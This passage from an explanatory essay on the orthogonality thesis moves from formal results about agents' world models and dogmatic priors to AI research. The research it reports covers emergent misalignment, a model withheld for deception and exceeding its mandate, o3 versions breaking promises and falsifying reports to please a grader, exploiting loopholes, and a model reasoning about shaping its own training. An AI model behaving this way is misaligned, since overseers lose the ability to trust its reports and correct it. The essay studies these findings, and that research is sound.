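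The proof recovers the probabilities from a series of choices the agent makes. Suppose pulling a lever turns wire into a good paperclip with probability 0.7, and we want to find this number by watching a robot that knows it. We tell the robot to pull the lever ten times, aiming for either at most r good clips or more than r, and to show which it has chosen with its first action. It should aim for more than r when r is 2, and for at most r when r is 9. It should switch when r reaches 7, because the chance of getting at most six good clips is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. From the switch, we can work out that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to 0.694 to 0.704.

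The robot doesn't have to be perfect. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in sequence, and suppose that for every goal up to that length its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered estimate is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the lever, this gives the following limits:

| | n = 101 | n = 10,001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
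| At least 90% as likely to succeed as the best agent | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| At least 10% as likely to succeed as the best agent | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Even a rather bad agent must have learned a lot if it sometimes succeeds at very long tasks. But the bound is loose for rare events. If the lever also has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire, the bound still allows an agent that is perfect at goals of up to 101 steps to overestimate that chance more than a hundredfold.

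A second theorem exempts agents that look only one step ahead. To get a good clip on the next pull, a robot has to know which lever is most likely to produce one, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover these probabilities, even roughly, from such an agent's choices.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

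An agent's choices usually fit many combinations of beliefs and goals, as *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out. Richens and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving the agent its goals, so they only have to infer its world model from its choices. They don't claim to know how the agent uses the model or whether it "knows" what its choices reveal.

Several papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random, and that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average. Nayebi also considers agents that see only part of their surroundings. Different hidden causes can then produce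 the same observations, so to perform well an agent must remember what helps it predict observations, but it doesn't have to identify the causes.

The agents in these theorems resemble the person who makes paperclips for pay, because they will work towards whatever goal someone gives them. A world model good enough for all of those goals would serve a paperclip maximizer as well as any other agent. This mildly supports orthogonality, because one world model can go with many goals. But it doesn't follow that an agent with only one goal needs such a model.

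### Agents with one goal

An agent may need to know very little to pursue a single goal perfectly. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much we learn about an environment by finding out which policy is best in it. They start by treating all possible sets of probabilities for the environment as equally likely. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that choose an action from the current state alone, and each is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which is best therefore gives us n × log₂ m bits of information.

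With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities, and computers commonly use 64 bits to store one number. An optimal agent may know much more than 46 bits about its environment, but its choices don't prove that it does.

By this measure, every goal that rewards some states more than others requires 46 bits of knowledge, so making paperclips takes as much as creating happiness. This fits strong orthogonality, but the figure is an average over random environments, where no goal is naturally harder than another. In our world, some goals require more knowledge than others, as curing cancer does compared with counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

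If a goal needs so little, a designer with limited memory can leave a lot out of the model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain what is safe to omit. Many agents plan by estimating the value of a state from the values of the states that might follow it:

value of s = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state,

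where γ makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions that assign values to states, if this calculation gives the same results with either model. The models can disagree about everything else.

Suppose an agent has to keep a vat of dye warm. The dye is now cold and red. Turning on the heater has a 0.9 chance of warming the dye and, independently, a 0.5 chance of turning it blue. The agent's model has the correct chance of warming but wrongly sets the chance of any colour change to 0.

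| After heating | True probability | Probability in the agent's model | Value if the goal is warm dye | Value if the goal is red dye |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm and red | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm and blue | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold and red | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold and blue | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the goal of warm dye, the expected value of heating is 0.9 whether we use the true probabilities or the agent's. The agent could run the vat for years without its mistake about colour making it do worse. Then someone gives it the goal of keeping the dye red. Under its model, the expected value of heating is 1, but the true value is 0.5, so it sees no reason to leave the heater off and may ruin half of its batches. If its model had left out colour, the agent couldn't have represented the new goal.

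Grimm and colleagues also prove that adding more policies and value functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until only the true one is left. The vat has four states, so four sufficiently different value functions would be enough, along with policies that between them try every action in every state. This agrees with the result about agents with many goals, because in both cases an agent that must be able to care about more things needs a more accurate world model.

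Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that aren't told which of several environments they are in. An agent must remember enough to tell two environments apart if they require different actions in the same state, but it may not need to if one action works well in both. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, observe that agents in complex environments often succeed with "a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics". They recommend separately testing an agent's knowledge of each important step, such as logging in to a website, instead of assuming that a generally competent agent models everything accurately.

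The paperclip machine and the machine that wants people to have jobs could share a world model because we gave them the same one. Two machines with limited memory, each trained for its own goal, might have quite different models, and swapping their goals could leave both incompetent until they had learned more. This is a problem for the view that we can replace an agent's goal without changing the rest of the agent, but not much of a problem for the strong form of the thesis. An agent that wants the dye to stay red has to learn about colour, but so does someone paid to keep it red.

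Agents also learn more than they need. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, trained a simulated robot arm with Q-learning to move its fingertip to any of four positions. They gave it no explicit world model and never rewarded it for reaching a particular velocity. They extracted a model of how the arm moves from the scores it assigned to actions, then used only that model to make a nearly optimal plan for reaching a target velocity. In another experiment, a simulated car trained on positions and one trained on velocities learned almost the same model. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

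This suggests that agents with different goals can learn similar models, including similar mistakes. But position and velocity are closely connected, since an agent can't predict where an arm will be without knowing how fast it is moving. The colour of the dye has no effect on its temperature, so we shouldn't expect the agent with the vat to learn about colour by accident.

### A false belief that protects itself

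The agent with the vat was wrong about something that didn't matter to its goal, but an agent can also be wrong about something that matters a great deal to its goal and never find out.

Suppose a paperclip machine makes half a ton of paperclips an hour from its usual alloy. It gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that using a different alloy even once would wreck the only press, so that nobody could ever make another paperclip. It gives the other 0.1 to the hypothesis that the new alloy would yield a ton an hour from then on. Switching has an expected output of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 tons an hour, compared with 0.5 for the usual alloy, so the machine doesn't switch.

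In fact, the new alloy is harmless and would double the machine's output. But both hypotheses predict the same results for the old alloy, so using it never moves the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1. The machine updates its beliefs correctly, chooses the best action given those beliefs, and makes half as many paperclips as it could forever. It would try the new alloy only if it expected less than 0.1 tons an hour from the old one.

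Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this can happen even to AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate. For any policy that a computer could follow, however bad, they construct a set of starting probabilities, called a dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Most of the probability goes to an environment that behaves normally until AIXI deviates from the policy, and then never gives it any reward again. Unlike Carl, who was certain his coin was fair, AIXI doesn't rule out any possibility in advance. But its weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language, so an unlucky choice of language is enough to cause the problem.

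Ann and Bob came to agree about their coin because they saw every toss, regardless of what they believed. AIXI's beliefs affect its actions, and its actions determine which evidence it gets, so it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but generally not of those it avoids.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's intelligence is relative to its prior, the probabilities it starts with. An AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum on a standard measure of intelligence that uses another. This weakens Armstrong's use of AIXI as an example of extreme intelligence with an arbitrary goal, since the prior has to be reasonable too. But a dogmatic prior could trap an agent devoted to human happiness as easily as one devoted to paperclips, so the result gives no reason to think that intelligence favours some goals over others.

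The trap depends on the machine believing that a failed test could be a permanent disaster. If a failed test would lose only an hour's production, the machine would expect to lose 0.4 tons in that hour and gain 0.05 tons in each later one. It would recover the loss after eight more hours. The trap also depends on the machine having no other source of evidence. A real machine could try the alloy on a scrap of old equipment, read about metallurgy or ask another factory. Most false beliefs are connected to so many other beliefs that an agent can test them with little loss.

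Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems worthwhile given its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The paperclip machine would pick the optimistic hypothesis about one time in ten and soon discover that it had been wrong about the new alloy. But if the alloy really did wreck presses, the machine would soon discover that instead, and no rule for exploring can distinguish the two cases in advance.

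### When knowledge is worth having

An agent with one narrow goal may need little knowledge, but a paperclip maximizer would need broad knowledge even though it values only one thing. A machine trying to use every atom of iron on Earth would eventually have to know about whales, because they contain iron. Bostrom expects agents to seek knowledge as a means to many different goals. He thinks the incentive would be especially strong for an agent that has a fairly unbounded goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence, since it could then shape the whole future.

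Information is worth whatever it adds to an agent's best expected result, as with the instruction in the sealed envelope. A fact that could never change the agent's decision is therefore worth nothing to it. The paperclip machine's better choice of factory site was the coast, with an expected 64 million paperclips. If it could find out beforehand whether the port would stay open, it would build on the coast in that case and inland otherwise, and could expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 million. The information is worth 16 million paperclips. With the same information, the machine that wants people to have jobs could expect 360 jobs instead of 300. Both machines would want the same forecast, although their goals differ.

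Ambitious agents with different goals probably would learn many of the same things, which is a good reason not to expect a paperclip maximizer to be an ignorant specialist. But this is only usually the best strategy, and Bostrom lists several cases in which an agent does better without some knowledge. If the resources needed to study the port could make more than 16 million paperclips, the machine should skip the study. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need to know much itself. An agent may also stop needing some of its intelligence, as a sea squirt larva does when it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. Because fixing inconsistent beliefs takes effort, an agent may be better off leaving some alone if nobody is likely to exploit them. And it might have a final goal that involves not knowing something, like a reader who doesn't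 want to hear how a novel ends.

Ignorance can also help an agent deal with others. The machine that couldn't lie about its castle did badly because attackers could infer from its silence that the castle was weak. If everyone knew that the machine had never checked the castle, attackers could infer nothing from its silence and would raid only the fields. The usual calculation, in which information never has negative value, assumes that other agents can't see what an agent knows.

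Most of these cases leave an agent with gaps in its knowledge rather than false beliefs about things that matter to it. The machine with the press is different, because it would like to know about the new alloy but thinks that finding out is too dangerous. Caring ten times as much about every paperclip would not change its decision, because both sides of the comparison would be multiplied by ten and it would still choose the old alloy.

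## What trained AI systems show

Developers have trained many systems that predict and plan well, and researchers know most about large language models. A language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about the world, and its developers then train it further to behave as they want. Nobody writes a utility function into it at either stage. Researchers study its goals by changing its training or its beliefs and observing how its behaviour changes.

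### Bad code and bad behaviour

If understanding the world tended to give a mind good values, it should be hard to make a capable model behave badly without making it less capable. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a little extra training, called fine-tuning, can make a well-behaved model behave badly. They fine-tuned several models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply whose code had a security flaw. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

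Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws in the code alone don't explain it. The models may have learned to act like the kind of assistant that would give a user flawed code without saying so.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data and models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong answers in one of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any of these fields caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four large models on insecure code and, for comparison, on matching secure code. Alignment scores,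 based on 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, fell in all four models after training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduces the effect in GPT-4o but cites earlier work that found no sign of it in Qwen3-32B.

These experiments support the claim that a capable system with bad values is possible, but only if the altered models stayed capable. The alignment scores aren't enough to tell whether they did. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code did about 20 percentage points worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It could have been lying, or it could have known less. A few thousand examples are a tiny addition to a model's original training, so they are unlikely to have erased most of what it knew. A better test would be to compare the models trained on secure and insecure code on the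 same mathematics and programming problems.

The results also suggest that developers cannot always adjust one part of a model's values without changing others. Models that learned to write insecure code also behaved badly in many other ways. This suggests that some combinations of traits are easier to produce than others, which matters for the claims about how difficult and how likely different combinations are. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well it would behave on that question afterwards. So the pattern seems to depend partly on what the model had already learned.

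These models' misbehaviour is uneven and can depend on context, so it does not show that they acquired a single evil goal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models looked well aligned in standard tests. But when their instructions mentioned coding, the models trained on more insecure code gave more misaligned answers. These models may just have learned to behave differently in different settings, whereas a paperclip maximizer might hide its goal for strategic reasons.

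A less controlled example is GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial model that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. If the model was more capable, its greater capability didn't make it behave well enough for its own developer, which is evidence against the hope that good behaviour comes automatically. We can infer little about the model's final goal, because deception can serve almost any goal.

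### Whether capable models come to share values

Diagonality predicts that final goals become more alike as intelligence increases. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues examined the related question of whether language models merely repeat opinions or have coherent values of their own. They tested whether a consistent utility function could account for models' stated preferences across many scenarios, and concluded that models' values become more coherent as the models become more capable.

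Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a test of coherence has to allow for noise. One standard approach is to assume that

P(choose A over B) = Φ(U(A) − U(B)),

where Φ is the function from Christiano's race between two projects. Suppose that a model chooses to save a forest over a museum 84% of the time, and a museum over a statue 84% of the time. Each choice implies a difference in utility of about 1. The difference between the forest and the statue should then be about 2, so the model should choose the forest over the statue 98% of the time. If it does, its preferences are coherent. If it chooses the forest only half of the time, no utilities will fit all three results.

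Coherence is different from convergence, since a model that always ranked the statue first and the forest last would be just as coherent. The finding of coherence fits Taylor's argument that intelligent agents are under pressure to make their preferences consistent.

Suppose the utilities of more capable models also turned out to be more alike. Shared training data could explain this without any tendency for intelligence itself to favour certain values. Developers train their models on much of the same text from the internet, and often reward similar kinds of answers. Even the increase with capability might be an illusion. If two models' underlying values have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation we measure will be

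0.8 × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r is the share of the variation in each model's measured utilities that reflects its values instead of noise. For two small, erratic models with r = 0.5, we would measure 0.4. For two large, consistent models with r = 0.95, we would measure 0.76. The large models would look almost twice as similar, although their values were no closer.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training small and large models on sets of text chosen to express different values. If diagonality is right, the large models should end up with more similar values than the small ones, whereas their values should differ at least as much as the small models' if shared data is responsible. The experiments on emergent misalignment are a modest step toward this test, since they train one model on different data to produce versions that behave very differently.

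Another difficulty is that a stated preference may not reflect what a model is trying to do. A model might answer that it would save the forest because it predicts that whoever scores this answer will approve of it.

### Changing a model's beliefs to find its aim

Developers often improve language models by reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to score their answers. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model trying to please the grader behaves just like one trying to do what its developers intend. This is a practical case of the ambiguity between beliefs and goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader.

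They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents, which implied that the grader rewards one thing while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences, and then gave both copies the same task. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate what they had read. If R is how often a copy does something, f, the gap is

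R(grader wants f, leadership wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, leadership wants f).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers had first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, which didn't work. For example, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. If the two parties are set against each other, the model can't assume that one supports what the other favours.

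The most striking results came from early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and must then either break its promise or fail to complete a coding task. The versions broke the promise at these rates:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
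| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The last column gives the ratio of the odds of breaking the promise under the two beliefs. Højmark and colleagues measured most of their other gaps by the logarithm of this ratio, because a rate already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move. They found the same pattern in another test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports.

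An early and a late version of the model could differ in other ways, such as how well they learn from documents. The researchers therefore also used harmless questions of style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in pairs. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

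The late version of o3 behaves rather like the machine with the sealed envelope. Its behaviour changes when its belief about the grader changes, which suggests that its aim has stayed the same. So even in a network that nobody designed with separate parts for beliefs and goals, researchers can sometimes change a belief and use the result to learn about a goal. The separation can still be useful even though Taylor is right that it may be untidy, as it was in the model that reasoned from EU law to the leadership's wishes.

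The goal the experiment reveals may not be a final goal. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. They studied only one training run at OpenAI, mostly with short programming tasks.

The method assumes that a model really believes what the documents imply. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) studied this assumption and, according to Højmark and colleagues, found that implanted facts behave much like genuine knowledge. The models used them in indirectly related tasks and stuck to them under hostile questioning, and their internal representations of them were close to those of real facts. But Højmark and colleagues found that models didn't always recall implanted facts in the middle of a task, even ones they could state when asked directly.

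*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Perhaps only some kinds of reinforcement learning make models seek reward. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warned that a negative result on a new model might mean only that the documents failed.

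### Which aims training favours

An invented example shows how reinforcement learning could give a model a goal involving its grader. Suppose the model can handle each task with either a habit that works only for that kind of task or a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. Each approach has a weight, and training raises that weight by 1% whenever the approach would have earned a reward. The 1,000 training tasks are divided equally among the kinds.

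If all 1,000 tasks are of one kind, the habit and the general strategy grow equally, so if the general strategy starts out rare, it stays rare. If there are 100 kinds, each habit grows on only ten tasks, while the general strategy grows on all 1,000. The table shows the general strategy's final weight divided by that of each habit.

| Kinds of task | General strategy starts at 1/1,000 | General strategy starts at 1/10,000 |
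| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 19 | 1.9 |

The amount of training is the same in every row, but more variety favours the general strategy. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate toy model, in which reward-seeking can also start out rarer and still win if the training is varied enough, as in the right-hand column of the table. Most arguments about what training favours are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The framework is meant to help researchers compare and test these arguments.

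The two toy models give some support to the idea that selection makes certain goals more likely. Developers also need variety in training to make a model generally capable, so variety and capability may tend to increase together. But it doesn't follow that all capable models will end up with the same final goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that could do equally well in training. For example, a model that wanted paperclips might try to score well so that its developers would deploy it. Training would reward it as much as a model that wanted high scores for their own sake.

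*toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the patterns a model has before reinforcement learning influence which ones training strengthens. Developers therefore have some chance to affect the outcome by teaching a model good habits first, but they also need to reward the right behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments with four games that each contained a loophole, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

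### What it costs to keep goals separate

Some critics think orthogonality describes real AI poorly because keeping an agent's goal separate from its knowledge takes too much computation. If an agent had a separate world model, planner and goal, its designers could replace the goal without changing anything else. But the agent would have to plan from scratch before every action and learn facts that were useless for its present goal in case it needed them for another. Engineers often avoid much of this computation by training an agent to go straight from situations to good actions, as in Q-learning. The resulting agent may be useless if someone gives it a different goal.

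This is a good reason not to expect every AI to have a replaceable goal, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't require an agent to be able to switch goals. An agent trained only to make paperclips could be efficient because it can't do anything else.

Some goals may also be harder to *teach* than others. If developers reward an agent only for winning the game Minecraft, it will probably learn nothing, because it almost never wins by accident. If they also reward it for exploring and gathering resources, it is much more likely to win, though it may come to value exploring for its own sake. In this case, reinforcement learning works better with a goal slightly different from the one the developers intended.

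Højmark and colleagues found a milder example. They trained gpt-oss-120b separately to please a grader, OpenAI's leadership or users, and it learned to please users least reliably. The model already leaned towards the grader, and in earlier attempts it had often reverted to putting OpenAI's policies ahead of users' requests. Pleasing users was therefore harder to instil than the other aims, but the researchers thought that more varied training would probably fix the problem.

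Neither example refutes strong orthogonality as Arbital defines it, because the strong form concerns an agent that already has its goal, not how hard it is to train an agent to have that goal. The examples are more relevant to which goals are likely to arise, since developers will tend to get the goals their methods can teach.

Another criticism is that morality emerges in any agent that pursues a goal. The paperclip machine has to rank its possible actions and decide whether the chance of making many more paperclips justifies a risk of making none. On this view, that is already simple moral reasoning. An agent with thousands of goals would face so many dilemmas that it might rarely do anything drastic. If each extra goal doubled the work of finding the best plan, 1,000 goals would multiply it by about 10³⁰¹.

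The machine ranks its actions only by how many paperclips they lead to, so this reasoning gives it no grounds to care about anyone. The argument allows the final goal to be arbitrary. Its estimate of the work also assumes that the agent examines every combination of goals, but a real agent would take shortcuts. People have many competing goals and still start wars. In language models, the good behaviour that developers want seems to depend heavily on training, and further training on a few thousand examples of bad code can undo some of it.

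### Models that influence their own training

In all of these experiments, people chose what the model learned from and what to reward, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent that could change itself would keep its goal. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, some control over its own training. The model rewarded each of its answers from 0 to 9 by whatever standard it liked. In half of the runs, Zhong also told the model in the prompt that it could use this chance to shape itself.

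Zhong ran the experiment 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, and every run ended somewhat differently. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings. Others said they loved the universe, sounded like loyal Party members or produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to say that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10".

This is slight evidence against the idea that minds free to choose their own values will all choose the same ones. But Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, and such a small model probably didn't understand how its ratings would change it. The model may have been more like the "ignorant" agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, which can damage its own goal by accident, than Gandhi refusing the pill.

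Some larger models reason about the effects of training. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* gives examples of a model that sometimes considered how its actions during reinforcement learning might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it went ahead anyway. It also sometimes produced requests to leave its output out of training. An agent trying to preserve its goal would need to reason this way, but so would one trying to help its developers train a better successor.

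To test reflective stability directly, researchers would need an agent that had a known final goal, understood how proposed changes would affect it, and could accept or refuse them. They could try to instil a goal, as Højmark and colleagues did when they trained models to please a particular party. But those researchers suspect that such training produces surface patterns more than deep preferences, so a model that gave up its new goal might never really have had it. A model that kept the goal would also be hard to interpret, because it might have done so only to please its grader.
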